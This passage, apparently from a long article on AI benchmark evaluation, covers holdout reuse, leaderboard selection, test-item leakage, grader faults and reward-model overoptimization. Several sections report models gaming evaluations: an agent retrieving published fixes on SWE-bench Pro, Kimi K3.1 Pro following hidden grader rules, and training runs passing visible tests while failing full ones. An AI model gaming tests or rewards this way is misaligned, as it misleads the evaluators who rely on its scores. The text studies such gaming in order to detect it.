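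4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a margin of one point, an invented series of submissions would produce these results.

| Submission | Score on hidden items | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.4% | 81% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 81% |
| 6 | 82.6% | 83% |

The participant can't tell that submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1 or that submission 3 was worse, so they can't use those small differences to build a better-looking entry.

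Because the margin is difficult to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it to s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the previous best, and n is the number of items. On 164 items, if the two submissions get different results on 12% of items, the margin is about 2.7 points.

Blum and Hardt tried their attack on 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard gave strongly inflated scores, while the Ladder showed only a small bias, even after they adapted the attack to it. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so using it would have done little harm to honest participants.

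The guarantee is weak for small tests. Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions on n test items. Ignoring constants, that is about 30 percentage points for 100 submissions on 164 items. Participants can also open several accounts and compare their results. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

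### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes another method, Thresholdout. It requires two sets of data from the same source, a training set that the analyst can see and a holdout set that stays hidden. The organizers choose a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget.

When the analyst asks about a model, the program calculates the model's average score on the training and holdout sets. If the difference is below the threshold plus noise, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from the budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

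Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 82% on the training set and 80% on the holdout, the analyst receives 82%. If it scores 90% and 80%, the analyst receives a number near 80%, such as 80.7%, and uses up one unit of the budget. Analysts who don't overfit to the training set can therefore ask a great many questions.

Dwork and colleagues simulated the danger of reusing a holdout set. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst picked up to 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined them into a model and measured over 63% accuracy on the same holdout set. When the analyst accessed the holdout set through Thresholdout, it no longer overfitted to that set.

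The settings in that experiment were looser than the proof requires. For 100 questions, a budget of ten and a tolerance of 5 points, the theorem requires a holdout set of about 55 million items. Thresholdout is therefore a sensible way to reduce leakage, but its guarantee does not extend to benchmarks of ordinary size. It also needs a training set that matches the holdout set, which many language-model benchmarks lack.

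A simpler approach is to tell developers only whether a model passed. After k such answers, the developer has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible histories. To make the estimate safe for every history, with an error of at most ε and a failure probability of δ, it is enough to have

n = [ln(2/δ) + k × ln 2] / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, a test set used once needs about 740 items. Each yes-or-no answer already obtained from it adds about 139, so ten answers bring the total to roughly 2,100.

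*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and software and keep the changes that score better. Its method reveals only whether to accept each change, and it divides the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions. These agents can request far more scores than a human team can, so limiting their feedback matters more.

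### Evidence that reuse does little harm

The mathematics describes the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examines what usually happens, using 120 competitions from the website Kaggle. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public scores.

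Public scores generally weren't too high. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences between public and private scores were within 2 points, and they were positive about as often as negative. Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had unusual problems, such as a public part with only 90 items or a split that wasn't random. Among the top tenth of submissions in one popular competition, public scores were about one point too high. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

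The size of the tests is part of the explanation. The competition with the one-point excess had 59,657 public items and 24,532 submissions. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and had made independent errors, the winner's score would have been only about 0.8 points too high.

Similarity between models further reduces the effect of reusing a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet and found that a pair of models was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When models make the same mistakes, a test set that happens to be easy or hard for them raises or lowers all their scores together, so it doesn't favor any one of them.

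Those figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two models' errors, which multiplies the best model's expected excess by √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. For 100 models on 164 items, the excess would fall from 7 points to about 4.4, which is still a serious error.

Researchers have proposed other explanations too. If developers check only whether a model beats the previous best, they are in effect using the Ladder voluntarily. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses an argument based on compression: if an informed outsider can reconstruct a model from a short description, the description can't contain many details learned from the test set.

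Kaggle's results suggest that score feedback does little damage on a large, hidden test set, but they apply only partly to language models. Many language-model benchmarks have only a few hundred items. Their questions are also often public, so developers can train on similar material as well as use the scores, and Kaggle's results don't measure the effect of that training.

### Selection on Chatbot Arena

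Chatbot Arena avoids fixed questions by letting users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A statistical model converts the votes into a rating for each language model. Leaked answers therefore matter little, but companies can still choose which scores to publish.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on a leaderboard and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but they disclosed this and also ran a direct test.

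Two identical copies of a Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the difference was noise. At that level of noise, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies should score about 20 points above a single copy.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The higher-scoring version may really be better, so it would be wrong to treat the whole difference as an illusion. Counting only the votes cast after that version was chosen would show how much of its advantage was real.

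Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they describe the results inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The direction of the effect is certain, because the expected maximum score rises with the number of versions, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

The private versions also gave companies more data, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt users send to it. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, without allowing companies to withdraw any, and limit each company to a small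 number of private versions, for example three at a time.

### Who could see FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

A benchmark can be hidden from the public but still available to the company whose model it tests. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but this became public only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%.

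Epoch explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50. OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Most of FrontierMath was therefore not a held-out set for OpenAI. The promise covered training, but a developer can also use problems to compare versions of a model. Even if OpenAI did not do this, the arrangement was weak because competitors did not have the same access and outsiders could not check.

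The 50 reserved problems allowed a check, but not a sensitive one. If a model scored about 25% on both the reserved problems and the 250 accessible ones, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points.

ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, uses several levels of secrecy. For the 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2, the organizer ARC Prize made three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each and used human results to make them similarly difficult.

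| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Development and practice | Tasks can enter training data |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the providers whose servers receive them | Testing commercial models | Providers could keep the tasks |
| Private | ARC Prize | Final scoring of competition entries that run offline | Scores can still guide later entries |

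The private set offers the best protection, but it can't test a model that runs only on a company's servers. The semi-private set can, with some risk that its tasks will leak. Because the sets are similarly difficult, a much higher score on the public set than on the others would suggest that the model had been exposed to the public tasks. With only 120 tasks in each set, however, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 13 points for a model that solves half the tasks.

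The first version of ARC-AGI used the same 100 private tasks in several competitions between 2020 and 2024. Although the tasks were secret, each reported score gave entrants a little information about them. ARC Prize recognized the risk of overfitting and introduced new tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

### Fixed sets, refreshed sets and anchor items

A fixed test set lets evaluators compare this year's model with one from three years ago, but its items are more likely to have leaked with each year that passes. Refreshing the set, as LiveCodeBench does, limits that exposure, but the new items may be harder than the old ones.

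The simplest way to link two versions of a test is to run the same models on both. Evaluators should do this while the old models are still available, because companies often withdraw them. If that isn't possible, they can include some of the same items in both versions as anchors.

Suppose last year's models averaged 60% on the anchors and 70% on the other old items. This year's models average 75% on the same anchors and 72% on the new items. The anchor score has risen by 0.69 in log-odds. If the models improved equally on the other old items, they would now score about 82% on them. They score 72% on the new items, so the new items are harder by 0.60 log-odds. A model that scores 80% on the new items would have scored about 88% on the other old items.

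This calculation fails if the anchors leak. Suppose this year's models scored 75% on the anchors but would have scored 68% without a leak. The new items would then be harder by only 0.25, and the 80% score would convert to about 84%. The leak makes the new items look harder than they are and adds four points to the converted score.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by replacing some anchors at each refresh and comparing the others with one another. If one anchor becomes much easier while the rest do not, evaluators should investigate it and probably drop it. The anchors also need to cover the same skills and range of difficulty as the full test, since models may improve faster at some skills than at others.

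### When to retire a set

Evaluators should write the rules for retirement before they see any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep a test because it favors a particular model or discard it because it doesn't. A reasonable set of rules would be to retire a test when:

- its answers appear online, or a developer confirms that it trained on the items;
- a gap against a reserve set exceeds a limit chosen in advance, and a repeat measurement with a control model confirms it;
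- developers have received as many scores or yes-or-no answers as the test was large enough to support;
- the best models score so close to 100% that differences between them are smaller than the margin of error.

If only a few test items leak, evaluators can keep using the test by removing those items and recalculating earlier models' scores on the rest, as long as they have saved the item-level results. They should check that enough items are left and that the mix of difficulty hasn't changed much.

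Once evaluators retire a test set, they can publish its items, the answers and the models' responses. Outsiders can then look for faulty questions and check past scores, which they couldn't do while grading was private. Any items that serve as anchors in a later version have to stay secret.

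## Finding the cause of a gap, or of a missing gap

If a model scores 12 points lower on the variants than on the original test, and the gap is too large to be chance, the model may have memorized the original items, but at least four other causes are common. The causes differ in which models' scores they should lower, on which items, and after which changes.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Result that would count against it |
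|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | Exposed models drop, mostly on items they can reproduce | A model older than the benchmark drops just as much |
| Benchmark-specific tuning | Little drop on close variants, more when the format or task type changes | Scores hold up in a new format |
| Brittle ability | Scores fall after changes that make the task no harder for people, on new items as well as old ones | New items survive the same changes |
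| Harder variants | Nearly every model drops, including unexposed ones | Unexposed models of similar ability do equally well on both |
| Faulty tests | The grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones on particular items, whichever model wrote them | Reviewers agree with the grader |

A model's ability is brittle if it can do a task only when the task comes in a familiar form. Removing test items from the training data would not fix this weakness.

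A gap can also appear because an agent looks up the answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that one Claude model retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. A variant with no published fix would therefore show a gap even if nothing had leaked into the training data.

Several causes can operate at once, so the order of the checks matters. Checking the graders comes first because a faulty one distorts every later comparison. Difficulty and wording come next because they determine how much of the gap is left to explain. Direct evidence of exposure comes last because a model can have seen a test item without benefiting from it.

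### Checking the graders

Evaluators can start by examining the pairs on which the model solved only one version. Suppose that out of 164 pairs, a model solves only the original in 14 and only the variant in six, a gap of 4.9 points. If the grader wrongly rejected the variant answer in five of those 14 pairs, the gap shrinks to 1.8 points.

Reviewers should also read the other six failures, without knowing which version each answer came from. If they look for faults only where the variants scored badly, they will find only faults whose correction shrinks the gap.

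OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how the choice of problems affects the fault rate a review finds. The benchmark has 500 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a model's patch works. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 problems that models had often failed, and said at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked the problems where such faults were most likely, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark.

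Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's problems were invalid. Even the lowest figure from OpenAI's audit is higher, so the two organizations probably counted different things as flaws. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate depends on the reviewers' criteria.

An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient. METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's automated grader with the judgment of open-source maintainers and found many patches that passed the grader but that the maintainers would not have merged. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, since more guidance or human feedback might have improved the patches. Still, a high pass rate can overstate how useful the patches are.

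Faults are common in other benchmarks too. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found problems in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. A wrong answer key penalizes a model that solves the problem. It can also expose a leak, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key may well have seen the key, unless the mistake is easy to make independently.

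Rescoring the models after repairs shows how much the faults affected their scores. According to a social-media post relayed by the website backlist, repairing 31% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, raised every model's score by 6 to 12 points. The post is weak evidence, but a rise for every model is what we would expect if the tests were faulty. In contrast, DeepSWE (2026) reports that pass rates and the order of the models changed little in version 1.1, which removed tests that passed or failed unpredictably and fixed some that had broken because outside software had changed.

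### Separating brittleness from exposure

Once the graders are sound and a trial on unexposed test-takers has measured the difference in difficulty, evaluators can test sensitivity to wording. They have to apply the same rewording to the benchmark items and to new items that the model can't have seen. Rewording the benchmark items alone can't separate brittleness from exposure, because either would lower scores. In this invented example, scores drop far more on the benchmark items than on the new ones.

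| Items | As written | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the benchmark | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Written after the training cutoff | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Brittleness should affect both rows, so it explains about 3 of the 12 points. The other 9 are specific to the benchmark's items, as expected if those items leaked. If the new items had also dropped by 12 points, there would be no reason to suspect a leak. The comparison assumes that rewording adds the same difficulty to both sets, so the same people or the same program should reword both. Changing one thing at a time shows how much of a gap each change accounts for, as in the tree-ring reanalysis from the Rocky Mountains.

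### MaxxBench

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, a set of altered coding tasks, in October 2026. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames, yet many agents did much worse.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a replication with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, a drop of 15.8 points. If the two sets of tasks were unrelated and each model had tried each task once, the margins of error would be about 13 points for DeepSeek and 12 for Kimi. The actual margins are probably narrower, because the tasks are paired and each model attempted every original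 task four times and every modified one twice. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, at least for Kimi.

The modified tasks may also be harder, because an unusual requirement gives an agent more to keep track of and the rewritten tests may contain new faults. Two models from different companies dropped by similar amounts, as would be expected if the tasks were harder. If added difficulty caused DeepSeek's whole drop, the same shift in log-odds would take Kimi from 83.8% to about 73%, leaving only about 5 points of its 15.8-point drop unexplained. The replication therefore can't rule out a difference in difficulty, but this calculation doesn't establish one, since DeepSeek may also have been exposed to the original tasks. Testing a reference model or a group of engineers on both versions could help settle the question.

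*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats the drops as a sign of "benchmaxxing", its term for benchmark-specific tuning. That explanation fits if developers trained on close imitations of particular DeepSWE tasks, but tuning to DeepSWE's general style would have helped with the modified tasks too. The drops could also come from training on the tasks themselves, from brittleness, or from added difficulty.

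### Test items that a model writes out unprompted

The main experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides much more direct evidence. It used four base models, which are language models not yet trained to answer as assistants. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a test question. After answering, the model would normally keep writing in the same format, so evaluation software cuts it off.

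The researchers let the models continue up to an output limit. After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next four problems in order, with their official solutions, and reproduced the original misspelling "examble". None of the four problems was in its input.

A test item counted as leaked only if a single item generated by the model contained the full question, all the answer options or other context, and the reference answer. For HumanEval, this meant the entire prompt and official solution. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases, renamed variables, or different programs that also worked. They did not count the question they had asked or the solved examples in the input.

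They applied this rule to 20 benchmarks and recalculated every score with the leaked items counted as wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | HumanEval score | HumanEval Anti-Hack | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average Anti-Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
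| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8 | 25.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Models are unlikely to reproduce this much text exactly unless they trained on it. The WinoGrande benchmark is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. All four models produced 13 to 14% of the test set, either this way or by recall. The researchers warn against reading these matches as leakage, but they still count them as wrong in the Anti-Hack average. The matches account for about a third of the 1.5-point drop in DeepSeek's average.

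The opposite error is to conclude that test items weren't in the training data because a model doesn't reproduce them. No model reproduced a complete item with its answer from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but a model may have memorized an item imperfectly, or memorized it well and not happened to write it out.

### Why the Anti-Hack score is a lower bound

Let L be the share of items that leaked and r the model's score on the rest. Let s be the score it would have had on the leaked items if it had never seen them. Its score without leakage would then be

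score without leakage = (1 − L)r + Ls

The Anti-Hack score is the first part, (1 − L)r. It equals the score without leakage only if s is zero, that is, if the model could not have solved any leaked item by itself. Since s can be anything from 0 to 1, the score without leakage lies between the Anti-Hack score and that score plus L. For DeepSeek on HumanEval, the range is about 68% to 77%. For ERNIE it is 3.7% to 100%, so we learn almost nothing about its programming skill.

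ERNIE's fall from first place to last is therefore evidence of how much its average depends on leaked items. It does not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models, because a strong model that had memorized easy problems would lose credit for problems it could have solved anyway.

Comparing a model's scores on leaked items with its scores on the other items is more informative. These figures for ERNIE are calculated from the published scores and leakage rates.

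| Benchmark | Items leaked | Score on leaked items | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA-Main, graduate-level science | 34.6% | 76% | 50% |

ERNIE scored 26 points higher on the leaked GPQA-Main questions than on the rest, where it scored 50%. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole benchmark, so leakage probably explains most of ERNIE's lead, unless the leaked questions happen to be easier. The other models' scores on the same two groups would show whether they are.

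The Anti-Hack score is also a lower bound only if the search found every leaked item that helped. The search can miss some on HumanEval+, which uses HumanEval's questions but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution. Its score of 84.8% falls to 78.7% if an item counts as leaked only when ERNIE reproduced both, and to 1.2% if reproducing the question is enough. ERNIE has memorized nearly all of HumanEval's solutions and very likely used some of them on HumanEval+, so 78.7% is not a safe lower bound.

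### Grading rules missing from the instructions

Assistant models rarely recite test items unprompted, but agents sometimes reveal memorized test content while they work. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker studied this in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 report for R40 Research that has not been peer reviewed. They found that in 23.3% of attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as if they were in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

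The replication used Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task and an automatic judge. In normal work, K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on 1 of 63. When the researchers wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning so that it would list its instructions, K3.1 Pro's lists contained apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3's on 6 of 66.

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro still listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In another task, the model considered applying a correction to a calculation and had a physical reason to do so, but decided against it, citing an instruction that the task did not contain. Its answer without the correction fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

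A model could guess some hidden rules, such as vocal ranges, which music textbooks also give, and an automatic judge can mistake a sensible assumption for a hidden rule. K3 helps as a control because guesses and judging errors should affect it too. A result of 9 tasks to 1 has a p-value of about 0.02 on the exact test for pairs, and the result from the lists is far stronger. K3.1 Pro may be better at guessing what a grader wants, but that doesn't easily explain why K3.1 would follow a rule after its instructions contradicted that rule.

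The comparison also suggests when the exposure occurred. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If so, K3.1 Pro probably learned the rules after the base model was finished. It might have seen the text of the tests or learned what scores well by attempting the same tasks many times, and either way the tasks were no longer held out.

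None of this shows how many points K3.1 Pro gained. The model may have passed some of these tasks without the rule, and may have used remembered rules on others without stating them.

### Membership inference

If a model recites nothing, evaluators can try membership inference, which uses the model's behavior to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest methods look for text with low perplexity, but routine text has low perplexity even if the model has never seen it.

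These methods often err, and their published accuracy can be misleading. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites an evaluation in which several of them performed barely above chance when the seen and unseen texts came from the same source. Some had done much better when the unseen texts were newer, but so had a classifier that didn't use the model at all, because the newer texts covered different topics.

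Braun tried to detect exposure from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a text. In simulations without contamination, an early version of the method gave false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the control set. A corrected version produced one apparently significant result on real models, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction. The method found nothing significant in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items, so it can also miss real exposure.

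For code benchmarks, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, report that an earlier method that used perplexity to detect whether a model had trained on a problem was right only about 40 to 50% of the time, no better than chance. They fine-tuned a stand-in model on part of a benchmark and trained a classifier to recognize how its answers differed between items it had and hadn't seen. When they applied the classifier to StarCoder-7B, it identified over 65% of 108 problems from the benchmark APPS known to be in that model's training data.

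A detector that catches 65% of leaked items may still flag mostly clean ones. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked, and the detector also flags 20% of clean items. It would flag about 33 leaked items and 190 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged items would have leaked.

Zhao and colleagues' classifier counts passing the tests as one sign that a problem was leaked. Leaked items tend to have high pass rates. StarCoder-7B's pass rate on the 108 leaked problems was 4.9 times its rate on the others, though some of that difference could come from easier problems. But a capable model also passes tests on problems it has never seen. Using such a detector to find out whether a high score comes from leakage or ability is therefore partly circular, because the detector already treats passing as a sign of leakage. Braun makes a similar objection to detectors that examine how a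 model processes the correct answer.

Another type of test looks at a whole benchmark at once. If a model predicts the items better in their published order than in thousands of random orders, it may have learned from the published file. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, applied this test to models that answer questions about medical images. Two of 12 combinations of model and benchmark gave a p-value below 0.01, but one of these was a false alarm. BLIP-2, an older model not trained for medicine, gave the same result on that benchmark, and the effect disappeared for both models when the researchers put the items in an arbitrary order. They attribute the effect to the way the published file groups questions from the same source.

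Two other detectors in the study also flagged BLIP-2, which is very unlikely to have seen the medical data. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using those two detectors only with a baseline model that hasn't seen the data. The same precaution is sensible for membership inference generally. If a test is significant for the suspect model and not for the baseline, it can support other evidence of exposure, but a result without a baseline is too unreliable to justify accusing a developer.

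### When no gap appears

ERNIE scored 100% on the HumanEval items it could recite and 100% on the few it could not. Comparing only these two scores would show no gap, even though nearly the whole test had leaked. The absence of a gap is therefore weak evidence that a score is sound.

The variants may have leaked too. Researchers often publish their variants with their results, so developers can then collect both versions. Even unpublished variants can lose their value if many people have written similar variants from the same original. A missing gap is more convincing if the evaluators wrote the variants after the model's training cutoff and kept them private.

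Training may also have covered the whole task type, which raises scores on both the original test and its variants. For example, Chen and colleagues trained Codex on problems formatted like HumanEval's.

A leak of test items can be hard to detect when scores are near the maximum, since a model that would score 97% without the leak can gain at most three points from it. Easier variants can also hide a leak. If memorization adds eight points to the score on the original test and the variants are easier by the same amount, the two scores match.

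A faulty grader shared by both tests is harder to notice. Let p be the true share of correct answers, f the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

reported score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

If f is 10% and g is 30%, a model that answers half the questions correctly on both versions scores 60% on each. Both scores are ten points too high, and the gap between them is zero. The same grader also shrinks real gaps. The reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − f − g), so a true gap of 12 points appears as 7.2 points.

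Evaluators can check whether their variants would reveal a leak by creating one on purpose. They take an open model that predates the benchmark, fine-tune one copy on the original items, leave another unchanged, and test both on the original items and the variants. If the fine-tuned copy gains 15 points on the original items and 3 on the variants, a similar leak in another model should produce a gap of about 12 points. If it instead gains 14 points on the variants, they are too similar to the original items to expose that kind of leak.

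## Held-out tests when the proxy is a training target

Benchmark items often end up in a model's training text by accident, but developers also train models on a proxy deliberately, by rewarding answers that score well on it. This makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not they are better, so the proxy score usually keeps rising. The quality it is meant to measure may rise with it for a while and then stall or fall. A second instrument used only at the end of training can show that the proxy has stopped tracking that quality, but not when it stopped, so developers need readings throughout training.

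### Gold and proxy rewards

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Having people grade every answer would be too expensive, and the same expense makes it hard to measure how far a reward model departs from human judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided it by replacing the human graders with another model.

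The researchers used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model marked the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

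They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

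Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The gold score rises faster with a larger α and starts falling sooner with a larger β. It peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. In this invented best-of-n example, α is 1, β is 0.25 and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
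|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 2.85 |

Picking from 22,000 answers gives the same gold score as picking from six, but the proxy score is three times as high.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. Optimizing a larger language model against the same proxy did not make the gold score peak noticeably earlier.

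Selecting answers that the proxy scores too high by chance, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. But it can't make the gold score fall if the errors follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

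The gold model is itself a stand-in for human judgment, and the experiment does not measure how far it departs from what people want. If the gold model scores confident answers higher than correct ones, proxies trained on its labels learn to do the same. Both scores can then rise while the answers get worse, because the models share the same error.

Later studies found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score rose roughly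 with √(ln M). If the score were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A formula with ln M fitted nearly as well for their smallest proxy. They did not test human preferences or train the language model itself.

### Reading both scores during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. A cheap language model served as the training judge. It checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company, about 20 times as expensive, graded answers to a separate set of questions.

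Both scores rose at first. For the largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence than the size of the gap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers do.

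Ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline. On science questions, the largest model averaged up to 57.4% over the last 200 steps with this change, compared with 50.4% without it. But the model trained without the change had peaked at 67.5% earlier in training. Stopping at that peak would have helped more, though identifying it would have required testing the model during training.

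The gap can also mislead when a model fails at everything. In one group of ten coding runs from *hacktrace* (2026), seven ended with models that passed the visible tests on at least 90% of problems but the full set of tests on fewer than 2%. Two other runs fell to zero on both measures, which left no gap. Developers should therefore plot both scores as well as the gap.

A faulty reward does not always harm the target. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small model on the same 250 Python problems. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests per problem. The more lenient original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart on held-out problems.

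Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 1.5 points, and the upper confidence limit for the loss was 0.75. The lenient tests also rewarded wrong answers about as often in the first steps of training as later, which suggests that the model kept making mistakes it already made and did not learn to exploit the tests. In the model from the first section, the proxy's offset was wrong but did not drift further. The trained models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models with more training might behave differently.

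### SpecBench

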